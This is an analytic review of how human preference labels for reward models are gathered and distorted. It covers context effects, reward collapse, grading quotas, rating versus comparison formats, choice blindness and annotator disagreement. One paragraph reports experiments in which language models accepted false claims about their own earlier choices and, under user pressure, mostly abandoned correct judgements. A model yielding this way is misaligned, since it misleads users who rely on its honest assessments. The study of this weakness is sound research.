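*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses all three effects as changes to an option's score. A decoy raises the score of the option it resembles, a close rival lowers it, and the compromise effect requires two other options to be present together. Knowing that a set contains similar answers therefore isn't enough to predict the direction of the distortion, because a similar answer may help another if it is slightly worse but may hurt it if it is equally good.

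Most of the evidence concerns people choosing for themselves. Seshadri and colleagues strongly rejected the independence assumption in two widely used choice datasets, SFWork and SFShop. Tomlinson and Benson reported correlations between the options people were offered and their preferences. People offered more oily sushi showed a stronger aversion to oiliness, and people chose more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer had high star ratings. An annotator who follows written instructions may be less affected by context than a shopper, but an instruction such as "choose the more helpful answer" is vague enough that context could still affect the choice.

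A dataset in which annotators always see the same number of answers may not reveal the problem. In an example from Seshadri and colleagues, a person choosing from a set of three picks A 80% of the time, and B and C 10% each. Under the independence assumption, the person would choose A over B in 89% of direct comparisons. Without that assumption, the figure could be anything, because the data contain no direct comparisons. Seshadri and colleagues prove that even their own model, which allows each option to raise or lower the score of every other, can't be uniquely determined from sets of a single size. A full ranking of four answers doesn't remove this limitation. Plackett-Luce breaks the ranking into choices from four, three and two answers, but the annotator has seen all four before making any of those choices. A developer could check for context effects by showing the same answers to some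 annotators in pairs and to others in larger sets.

### Reward collapse

Even an accurate ranking doesn't directly show how much better one answer is than another. The Bradley-Terry formula estimates this gap from disagreement between labels, but a prompt with a single ranking has only one label per pair, so the labels can't disagree. Widening the gap between a chosen and a rejected answer always lowers the loss slightly, so something other than the labels has to limit the gap.

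Song and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, proved that a reward model trained only on rankings gives every prompt's scores the same spread if it is flexible enough, and trained for long enough, to fit every ranking. They call this reward collapse.

A case with four answers shows why. Suppose their scores, r₁ to r₄ from best to worst, must lie between 0 and 10. The total Bradley-Terry loss is the sum of ln(1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) over the six pairs in which answer i ranks above answer j. Raising the best answer's score or lowering the worst's always reduces the loss, so they go to 10 and 0. Moving either middle score reduces the loss on some pairs and increases it on others, and the total is lowest when the four scores are approximately 10, 6.7, 3.3 and 0.

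This calculation doesn't depend on the prompt or the quality of the answers. Four short stories of gradually declining quality get the same scores as four answers to "What is the capital of New Zealand?", two of which say Wellington and two Auckland. The reward model should score the two correct answers about equally and far above the wrong ones, but it puts the same gap between the two correct answers as between a correct answer and a wrong one.

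In reinforcement learning, the language model can then earn as much reward for a trivial improvement as for correcting an error.

Song and colleagues propose a remedy: changing the training objective according to the prompt. If the objective simply adds up the gaps, the best scores in the four-answer case are 10, 10, 0 and 0, which suits questions with right and wrong answers. Other functions spread the scores more evenly and suit open-ended prompts. In their experiments, using one function for all prompts reproduced the collapse, while matching the function to the prompt largely avoided it. The remedy requires knowing which prompts are open-ended, and that information has to come from a source other than the rankings.

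Reward collapse is the limiting case in which the reward model fits each ranking perfectly. Training usually makes only one pass through the preference data, which leaves less opportunity for a perfect fit. Training on one prompt also affects the rewards for others, so conflicting labels on similar answers can limit the gaps between rewards, as repeated votes on one pair would. Neither effect guarantees that the gaps will be the right size.

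High ranking accuracy can also hide damage that the ranking doesn't measure. In *ECHO* (2026), researchers used Plackett-Luce to train the language model Llama-2-7B directly on ranked lists of four items from a driving task. The model identified the top item in 99.5% of 600 new lists, but almost everything it wrote degenerated into repetitions of a single token. Fourteen of 17 families of base models failed in a similar way. This collapse affects the language model's own output and has a different mechanism from reward collapse, and the driving lists aren't a typical sample of human preferences.

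### Grades under a quota

A quota removes most of the absolute information that grades appear to supply and rankings lack. Suppose a language model answers one prompt well and another badly, and annotators must give each set of four answers one top grade (3), two middle grades (2) and one bottom grade (1). Both sets then receive the same mix of grades.

| | True quality | Grades under the quota | Average quality | Average grade |
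|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 9, 8, 8, 7 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor answers | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 |

The annotators made no mistakes, but the grades are misleading as absolute scores. An answer of quality 4 has a higher grade than answers of quality 7 and 8. Across the 16 possible pairings of a good answer with a poor one, the good answer has the higher grade in five, the same grade in six and the lower grade in five. The grades account for only about 7% of the variation in quality.

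A reward model trained to predict these grades would learn to give no credit for whatever separates the good set from the poor one. If all four good answers were factually correct and all four poor ones were wrong, correct and incorrect answers would have the same average grade. Training on more data of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

The quota does much less damage to comparisons within each prompt. The top answer beats the other three and each middle answer beats the bottom one, which gives five correct pairs per prompt. The two middle answers are truly tied, so a developer who keeps only "chosen" and "rejected" answers drops that pair. The training pairs also omit the size of the gaps, so a set with qualities of 9, 3, 3 and 2 would produce the same five pairs as the good set. Reward models normally train on comparisons within a prompt, so they don't use the between-prompt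 information that the quota destroys.

This favourable result depends on the quota matching how quality is distributed in the set. If two answers have quality 9 and two have quality 3, one of the excellent answers has to share a middle grade with one of the poor ones. Three of the six pairs are then ranked correctly. The quota creates a false preference between the two excellent answers and another between the two poor ones, and it turns a pair with a true gap of 6 into a tie. Questions with right and wrong answers will often produce sets like this.

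### The same error in staff appraisal

Companies that force managers to grade employees on a curve have the same problem with absolute readings. McEntire (2025), in *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation*, simulated a company of 994 engineers in 142 teams of seven. Each manager knows exactly how talented every team member is, and marks the best for promotion and the worst for dismissal. When engineers were assigned to teams at random, 32% of those marked for dismissal were outside the company's true bottom 15%. The error rate for promotions was the same.

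A short calculation gives the same figure. The worst member of a seven-person team falls outside the company's bottom 15% only if all seven members do, which has probability 0.85^7, or about 0.32. If raters must give one answer in every set of four a bottom grade meant for the worst quarter of all answers, the probability that a set's worst answer falls outside that quarter is 0.75^4, also about 0.32.

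Marks are more often wrong when teams differ in talent than when people are assigned to teams at random. When McEntire let about half the variation in talent lie between teams, 53% of the marks were wrong. A language model's answers resemble the case of unequal teams if some prompts are much easier for it than others.

McEntire describes the outcomes of forced ranking as indistinguishable from random allocation, which overstates the result. Drawing names at random would make about 85% of the marks wrong. The managers also ranked every pair of people within their own teams correctly. The errors come from treating a person's rank in the team as their rank in the company.

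McEntire doubts that companies can fix this, because no manager knows all 994 engineers and joint meetings favor the most persuasive managers. The problem is smaller in annotation, because one person can grade answers to many prompts. If the quota in the earlier example covered all eight answers together, with two top grades, four middle and two bottom, good answers would win 12 of the 16 comparisons with poor ones and tie the other four. The batch would still have to be large and varied enough to represent the answers as a whole.

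### The case for quotas

Employers adopted quotas because supervisors who grade freely tend to be lenient and to give nearly everyone similar grades. Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013), in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, tested quotas in a laboratory. Participants formed groups of three workers and one supervisor. The workers counted sevens in blocks of random digits, and after each round the supervisor saw each worker's exact output and graded it from 1 (best) to 5. A grade of 1 earned the worker a €10 bonus, and a grade of 5 earned nothing. The supervisor earned money from the group's output but didn't pay for the bonuses. In the first part of the experiment, supervisors in half the groups graded freely. In the other groups, the supervisor had to give one worker a 1 or 2, one a 3, and one a 4 or 5.

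With free grading, 82% of the grades were a 1 or a 2, according to the fuller account in Berger's doctoral thesis. Supervisors under the quota were still as lenient as the rules allowed, strongly preferring a 1 over a 2 and a 4 over a 5, but their workers produced about 6% to 12% more. The benefit was less clear when workers had already experienced free grading, and the quota did harm in a version that let workers sabotage each other.

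The increase in output has no counterpart in preference labelling. Employees work harder, resent unfairness or undermine colleagues because they know that someone will grade them, but an answer is already finished when the annotator reads it. The performance gain in a 2005 simulation by Scullen and colleagues has no counterpart either. According to Berger's summary, the simulation found that forced distributions raise performance at first by driving low performers out of the firm. Neither result shows whether a quota makes the grades more accurate.

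Leniency may have different causes in the two settings. The supervisors had precise figures, so their leniency didn't come from failing to notice differences. Berger found that supervisors who cared more about other people's welfare gave more generous grades. Annotators have no colleague to protect from a bad grade, but human ratings of language-model answers also tend to bunch near the top of the scale. The problem that quotas address therefore exists in both settings.

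In the two-prompt example, a lenient annotator with a free five-point scale might give all four good answers a 5 and all four poor ones a 3. These grades get all 16 comparisons between the prompts right but don't rank the answers within either prompt. The quota recovers all ten real differences within the prompts but loses the distinction between the prompts. Its grades are therefore more useful for a reward model that trains only on within-prompt pairs.

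However, a quota requires distinctions even where an annotator sees none. In two experiments by Bull, Schleicher and Green (2008), in *Rater Reactions to Forced Distribution Rating Systems*, raters found a forced distribution more difficult and less fair than a traditional scale. They also found rating more difficult and less fair when the people they were rating differed little in performance. This finding seems more likely to carry over to annotation than the productivity results, because it concerns the person giving the grades. More difficult ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, but an annotator who can't separate four similar answers may grade them by length or position, as with any forced choice.

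Cardinaels and Feichter (2021), in *Forced Rating Systems from Employee and Supervisor Perspectives*, argue that forced ratings are less likely to improve performance when supervisors assess subjective qualities. The laboratory gains came from a task with an exact count of correct answers, while annotators mostly judge qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, so the gains may not carry over to annotation. This is only a modest caution, because the theory concerns employees' performance.

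Even in staff appraisal, the evidence is limited. Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021) knew of only one earlier study, the experiment by Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, that compared a forced distribution with grades that supervisors chose freely. There is no known controlled test of quotas for preference labels used to train reward models. Such a test would need the same annotators to grade comparable sets of answers with and without a quota, and an independent check on the order within each set. It should include sets of near-equal answers and sets split between right and wrong answers, where a quota is most likely to create preferences that the annotators don't have. A developer who mainly wants to prevent grades from bunching can also replace them with pairwise comparisons that allow ties, which bring out differences between answers to the same prompt without fixing the number of differences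 in advance.

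## Experiments that change the question put to annotators

Researchers have not tested quotas in preference labelling, but they have compared more common formats by asking annotators different questions about the same answers, or about answers to the same prompts. The results vary widely. Ratings and comparisons agreed on only 41% of pairs in one study but matched closely in another. Much of this variation depends on who answered each question and how the researchers combined the labels.

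### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from early 2023. In the rating format, annotators saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 7, considering its accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their overall impression. In the comparison format, they saw both answers and chose the better one, or pressed a button labelled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Four people rated each answer, and four people compared each pair.

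To see whether the formats agreed, the researchers combined the labels of three annotators per format and counted the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer wins | Comparison: second answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: first answer wins | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
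| Ratings: second answer wins | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. Most of the roughly 60% disagreement the paper highlights comes from pairs where one format produced a tie and the other a winner (45.0% of all pairs). The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

Even so, 40.6% agreement is low. If the ratings and comparisons had been unrelated but had the same overall shares of ties and wins, they would have agreed on about 33% of pairs by chance.

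Ties were common in the ratings partly because the scores bunched near the top. About 80% of answers scored above 4, and many got a perfect 7. Two answers that score 7 are tied, even if the annotator would prefer one in a side-by-side comparison. Averaging may have created more ties. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between annotators, they rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number, so 5.33 and 4.67 both became 5. Ratings produced ties in 40.8% of pairs and comparisons in 30.9%, but the words "Use Sparingly" probably account for some of that difference.

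The ratings and comparisons also came from different people: of the 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 13 gave ratings and 13 made comparisons. The mismatch between formats therefore includes ordinary disagreement between people, which was considerable. Agreement between one worker's comparisons and the combined view of three others was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, agreement between the two formats was about 63% (40.6% full agreement plus half of the 45.0% where only one format gave "equal"). Changing both the people and the format produced no more disagreement than changing the people alone. Unrelated labels would score roughly 55%, so both figures indicate weak agreement.

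The two figures aren't fully comparable. The 62.7% compares one worker with three, while the 63% compares combined labels on both sides. Combining labels should remove some noise, so if the formats were equivalent, the second figure should have been somewhat higher. A real effect of format is therefore plausible, but its size is unclear.

Bansal and colleagues also gave both tasks to GPT-3.5, which removes differences between people. Its ratings and comparisons agreed on 42% of about 42,000 pairs and gave opposite winners for 9%. Its ties had a different meaning from people's ties, because the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" if its choice changed. Many of these ties may therefore reflect sensitivity to order.

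### What a second answer changes

In a third format, annotators saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. For 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different preference than the separate ratings did. Both formats used the same scale, so the number of points can't explain the mismatch. Seeing a second answer may change how people rate the first, or ratings may vary this much whenever people repeat them. A second round of separate ratings would have distinguished these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

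Annotators' written explanations somewhat support the first possibility. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling" and set a long list of rules, which both answers broke. The raters checked the answers against the rules and scored them 4 and 2. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the one that scored 2, and one of them called the higher-scoring answer "kind of boring in comparison". Because both answers broke the rules, the rules didn't help much in choosing between them, so these annotators used another criterion.

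The example doesn't establish a general pattern. The paper's abstract reports the reverse, that annotators favoured denser answers when rating and more accurate ones when comparing. The two formats disagreed somewhat more often when the answers had close ratings. The average gap between the two ratings was 1.28 points when the formats produced opposite winners and 1.58 when they produced the same one.

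Preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, so length had no visible effect on the comparisons. But the researchers had capped answers at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so a long answer had little chance to look more thorough than a short one.

### Reward models trained and judged in each format

To test whether these differences carried over to reward models, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, leaving out ties. They used GPT-3.5's labels because they had too few human labels. Each reward model chose the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts, and people judged the chosen answers against answers from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

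| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Ratings | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Each reward model did better than the other when people judged in the format it was trained on, but the evidence is stronger for comparisons than for ratings. The comparison-trained model led by 5.9 points when people made comparisons, while the rating-trained model led by only 0.7 points when they gave ratings. With 553 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of up to about two points, so the smaller lead could easily be noise.

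The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge and the reward models used a different network, RoBERTa-Large. The rating-trained model won by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated the answers, and the comparison-trained model won by 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 compared them. The pattern remained when the researchers converted the ratings to chosen and rejected answers and used the same loss for both models, so the loss function wasn't the cause. However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so a reward model that learned GPT-3.5's tendencies in one format would do well when GPT-3.5 judged in that format, whether or not people shared those tendencies.

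Developers who collect and evaluate in a single format could still mistake a match between formats for an improvement in quality.

### Comparisons and rubrics in legal work

To find out which format is more accurate, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from either. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, built one for 30 realistic legal tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement or preparing questions for a client interview. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance, and treated this intended order as correct.

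The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. In the rubric format, a lawyer scored three documents, one from each level, against criteria that legal experts had written for that task. In the comparison format, the lawyer judged all three pairs of documents and had to choose a winner each time. Lawyers switched formats from one task to the next, so the same group supplied both kinds of judgement, but no lawyer judged the same task in both formats.

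Comparisons recovered the intended order far better than rubric scores did. For each task and format, Yang and colleagues pooled the judgements, ranked the three levels and calculated the rank correlation with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.92 minutes each, compared with 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

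The two methods differed much less on individual judgements. A single comparison favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time. When the researchers used rubric scores to choose between two documents, the higher level won 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Pooling judgements widens this gap. Each pair of levels within a task received 17 comparisons on average. The majority of 17 independent judgements is right 93% of the time if each judgement is right 66.9% of the time, but only 64% of the time if each is right 54.2% of the time. The 66.9% figure is therefore more relevant to a developer who buys one label per pair.

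### Whether the constructed order favours comparisons

The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so someone who always chose the longer document without reading either would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly. Excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by reversing which document in each pair was longer. They kept the excellent document and generated a new lower-level document that was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old one had been shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 comparisons of the new pairs. The excellent documents won 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3% of the original ones.

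A simple model divides the original advantage into a part Q that doesn't depend on length and a part L that does. Reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L:

win rate before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

win rate after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving for the two parts gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length was therefore associated with about two thirds of the excellent documents' advantage over an even split, and they would have won about 57% of comparisons at equal lengths. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share that doesn't depend on length.

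The lawyers were not necessarily biased, because a longer document may cover more of what a client needs, and generating a longer version may have improved the lower-level document. But 57% is much closer to the 54.2% for rubrics. Nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so it is unclear how much of the advantage for comparisons would remain.

The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to this order. They were written to check work on particular tasks, not to detect the six qualities in the prompt. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities, but most of those concerned completeness. On about three quarters of the criteria, documents from different levels received the same mark. When more than one lawyer scored the same document, the reliability of their scores was moderate, at 0.442 (1 would be perfect agreement). Lawyers therefore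 partly agreed on the scores, but the scores had little to do with the intended order.

The way the researchers checked the quality levels also favored comparisons. They asked a senior lawyer to review the approach and had GPT-5.4 compare documents from adjacent levels. It preferred excellent to good in 69 of 100 pairs, and good to intermediate in 67. This confirmed that a judge could distinguish the levels in pairs, but the researchers did no equivalent check for the rubrics.

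Results by experience also raise doubts about the intended order. Lawyers with up to seven years in practice favoured the higher level in about 74% of comparisons, but those with at least 20 years did so in only 56%. If the order reflected legal quality well, more experienced lawyers should have agreed with it at least as often. However, the senior group had just seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance.

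The study therefore makes a good case that comparisons are faster, but a weaker one that they are more accurate.

### Ratings and comparisons from the same people

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained reward models on both ratings and comparisons from people. Three to five annotators judged each pair of answers. They first rated both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers didn't allow ties because they wanted annotators to look for small differences rather than avoid choosing. Annotators could mark a pair as invalid if both answers were too poor to be worth comparing.

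When the same people rated two answers and then chose between them in one session, their preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But they may simply have picked the answer they had just rated higher, so the correlation doesn't show which one they would have chosen without rating them first.

When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the combined preference still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons reveal differences too small for a five-point scale. However, the way they combined labels could produce such preferences by chance. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. If annotators saw no difference and chose "slightly better" for either answer at random, the average would round to zero, meaning no preference, unless at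 least three of them chose the same answer. At least three would agree 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% with four and always with five. Some of the 45.5% probably reflects real differences, but the figure alone doesn't show how much.

Forbidding ties didn't eliminate them from the dataset, because annotators' choices averaged to zero on 22% of pairs. The researchers removed these pairs before training, along with the 10% of pairs where even the three most similar labels were far apart.

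In the forced choice, the second answer won slightly more often than the first, by 41.6% to 36.5%. It also came out ahead in the separate ratings, by 39.3% to 33.9%, which suggests that the forced choice did not cause the gap. The second answer may more often have come from a stronger model, or annotators may have favoured the answer they read last in both formats.

The reward models all started from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One learned to predict helpfulness ratings directly, and the others used versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The most successful version multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, m, which was 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

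loss = −m ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

For the same difference in scores, a "much better" label therefore pushes three times as hard as a "slightly better" one.

| Human labels used for training | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
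| Ratings, then comparisons with strength as a weight | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if training makes full use of the labels. The similar scores for ratings (93.0) and weighted comparisons (92.7) support this. Leaving out preference strength scored 1.2 points lower than using it as a weight, but using it as a margin did no better than leaving it out, so the benefit depends on the method. On RewardBench's 2,985 test items, gaps of a few tenths of a point are too small to interpret.

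Combining both kinds of label gave the best result in the table, but again only when strength acted as a weight. Adding comparisons to the rating-trained model gave 92.7 without strength and 93.0 with a margin, neither of which improved on ratings alone. In earlier experiments, preferences converted from ratings had trained weaker Bradley-Terry models than direct comparisons did. Comparisons may therefore add some information even when annotators have already rated both answers.

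### Explaining a choice after a swap

Wang and colleagues also had their annotators write down why they preferred an answer. A model trained to write a justification before naming the winner scored 88.1, lower than the 90.0 scored by a version trained only to name the winner. Wang and colleagues caution that their dataset is small and the explanations are free-form. Written reasons may also be an unreliable guide to why people chose an answer.

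Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method from psychology to test how well people keep track of their choices. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for an explanation. Most people didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they hadn't made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

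Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's public preference dataset. After some of the choices, participants saw a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain why. In four of the 20 trials, it was the answer they had rejected. By Wu's measure, participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

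In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next screen showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% probably overstates how many swaps people missed. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the explanation explicitly said that the answer on screen was the wrong one. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine described them in a final questionnaire but had never objected during the task. Some people also wrote explanations that matched their original choice instead of the answer in front of them. Participants may have noticed a problem and assumed it wasn't their job to report it.

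The swap happened after the choice, so a reward model trained on these labels would have learned from the answer participants originally picked. The experiment shows that people have a poor grasp of their reasons for a choice, but it doesn't show that the recorded labels were wrong. Wu argues more broadly that the way people are questioned shapes their preferences, but participants never judged the same pair twice, so the experiment couldn't show whether their choices would have changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. According to Wu, they found that simple changes in wording or display shifted annotators' preferences.

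Participants may also have lacked strong preferences to begin with, which would make it easier to forget which answer they had chosen. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Given these results, a sensible written justification doesn't prove that the annotator chose carefully, or even that the interface recorded the right answer. Asking annotators to confirm their choice on the next screen may not catch these errors either.

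Wu also tested a version of the swap on 15 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, by telling them they had chosen the other answer. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Unlike the human participants, the models could check their earlier reply in the conversation. When that reply contained a choice without reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the user correctly named the model's choice but said the other answer was much better, the median model gave way in 91.4% of trials. Replacing annotators with language models therefore doesn't guarantee stable preferences, although newer models may behave differently.

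### Separating the format from the people and the answers

Bansal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested ratings against pairwise comparisons, but they reported their results differently. The two studies can be compared by the share of pairs that had a tie in one format and a winner in the other. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, about 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, and annotators preferred one answer in 45.5% of those, or 12% of all pairs. Another 7% of all pairs had unequal ratings but no overall preference. The total is about 20%, compared with 45% for Bansal and colleagues.

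The designs of the two studies probably biased their figures in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues had the same people answer both questions in one session, which encourages consistent answers, and they removed outlying labels. Bansal and colleagues used different people for each format, so disagreements between people look like effects of format. The effect of changing only the question probably lies between the two figures. To measure it, researchers could give the same annotators both formats several days apart and repeat some items in the same format to check how consistent each annotator is. None of the experiments included that repetition.

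The length of the answers also limits how far the results apply. Alpaca's answers averaged fewer than 50 words, while half of the pairs of legal documents differed in length by about 600 words or more. The first study found no length effect, but this may be weak evidence about the longer answers that current models often write.

The legal documents were also artificial because all six qualities rose or fell together. Real answers are often better on some qualities and worse on others, and a rubric can give each quality an explicit weight. When Yang and colleagues tested documents with mixed strengths, comparisons again recovered the intended order more often than rubrics did (58% versus 45%). But the judge was GPT-5.4, so it is unclear whether lawyers would show the same pattern.

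Like the earlier work on ties, these studies didn't isolate the effect of forcing a choice. Bansal and colleagues allowed ties but discouraged them, while neither Yang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues allowed them. Each study also changed other parts of the task when it changed the format.

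## What published preference datasets record

Developers collect preference labels to train models, and most of the datasets they publish keep only part of what annotators recorded. A few keep ties, individual votes or repeated ratings of the same answer. Researchers can use these to measure how often annotators see no difference, disagree with each other or contradict themselves.

### What developers kept and threw away

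OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT and Anthropic's public comparisons, both from 2022, record the order in which annotators ranked the answers but not how strongly they preferred one to another. Meta also collected preference strength, for Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024. For Llama 3, it merged the two strongest of its four grades and discarded the two weaker ones.

Merging loses the difference between a large improvement and a moderate one. Discarding weak labels removes many of the choices that the format forced, because an annotator who saw no difference still had to pick a winner and would probably have marked the preference as weak. But the recorded strength isn't always a good guide to how close the answers are. If one annotator finds A slightly better and another finds B much better, only the vote for B survives. As with discarded ties, the remaining votes can overstate the gap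 between two answers, and the training data no longer show how often annotators hesitated.

Published datasets can also omit disagreement between annotators. The original public release of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 (2024) contained only combined scores from several annotators and left out the samples with high disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later published the individual labels for HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref.

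### How often people call a tie

Guo and colleagues found that ties made up 29.4% of the votes in one data release from Chatbot Arena, the site where visitors compare chatbots. GPT-4 gave both answers the same score in 17.0% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular AI-labeled dataset.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports a much lower tie rate for Chatbot Arena. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes that picked a winner, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% for closely matched pairs, in which the better chatbot won no more than 60% of those votes.

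The two figures are calculated differently. The 29.4% is the rate across all votes, including those on pairs of chatbots that rarely met. The 11.4% is the rate for the median pair among those with at least 200 votes. Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so they are more likely to reach that threshold. In the median pair, the better chatbot won 82% of the votes that had a winner, and people call fewer ties when one side is much stronger.

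Selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because nine tenths of the pairs in Lee's analysis had tie rates below 23%. The definition of a tie may account for some of the rest. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can also vote that both answers are bad, and Guo and colleagues don't say whether their 29.4% includes those votes. Someone can think two answers are bad and still prefer one, so a high rate of "both bad" votes would be weaker evidence than a high rate of ties that people can't see a difference.

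Closely matched chatbots often give answers of unequal quality to a particular prompt, so equally good answers should tie somewhat more than 21.1% of the time. In the earlier Rao-Kupper examples, such answers tied a third of the time with θ = 2 and two thirds of the time with θ = 5, so a θ of 2 is plausible for these voters, while a θ of 5 looks too high. If equally good answers tie 21% to 33% of the time, breaking the ties at random would shrink small differences in score by about 4% to 11%.

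That would be a modest loss, but the votes don't show whether people would break ties at random. Paid annotators may also use a tie button more or less often than volunteers who wrote their own prompts.

### When annotators disagree with each other

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing a winner or a tie and marking each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Its annotators reviewed both answers in a pair and scored each from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores to preferences, treating a gap of 1 point as slight and any larger gap as significant.

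Preferences here count as diverging when annotators disagree about which answer is better and at least one has more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, or about 31% of the two datasets combined. Agreement between annotators was low in both, at 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

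HelpSteer2's lower rate is weak evidence for its rating format, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and annotators. The sharpest disagreements are more common in HelpSteer2. In 15% of its pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one answer while another significantly preferred the other, compared with 11% in MultiPref.

A high rate of disagreement also doesn't prove that annotators have different tastes. Suppose that one answer in every pair is better by 2, and that four annotators choose independently according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each picks the better answer 88% of the time, so all four agree on only 60% of pairs. The other 40% would contain a disagreement even though everyone had the same taste. This calculation leaves out ties and the exclusion of slight preferences, but it shows that random error alone could produce a rate close to MultiPref's.

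The argument that annotators disagreed because their tastes differ therefore depends on what they disagreed about. Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to list the causes of disagreement, then three of them classified 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have more than one cause. The table shows the causes that reached 10% in at least one dataset.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
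|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, for instance in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and other faults in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual preferences rather than errors. They found that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements.

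The three researchers agreed fairly well on the causes, but they inferred them from the text of the answers. This is a particular problem for length, the most common cause. One MultiPref prompt was about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Annotators who disagreed about these answers may have wanted different amounts of detail. Or one of them may have been in a hurry and taken length as a sign of quality, or skimmed the long answer and missed its useful parts. The labels would be the same in each case.

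### When annotators disagree with themselves

Having annotators label the same items twice can help show whether they disagree because their tastes differ or because they are guessing. People with settled tastes should mostly repeat their labels, while people who are guessing will often change them.

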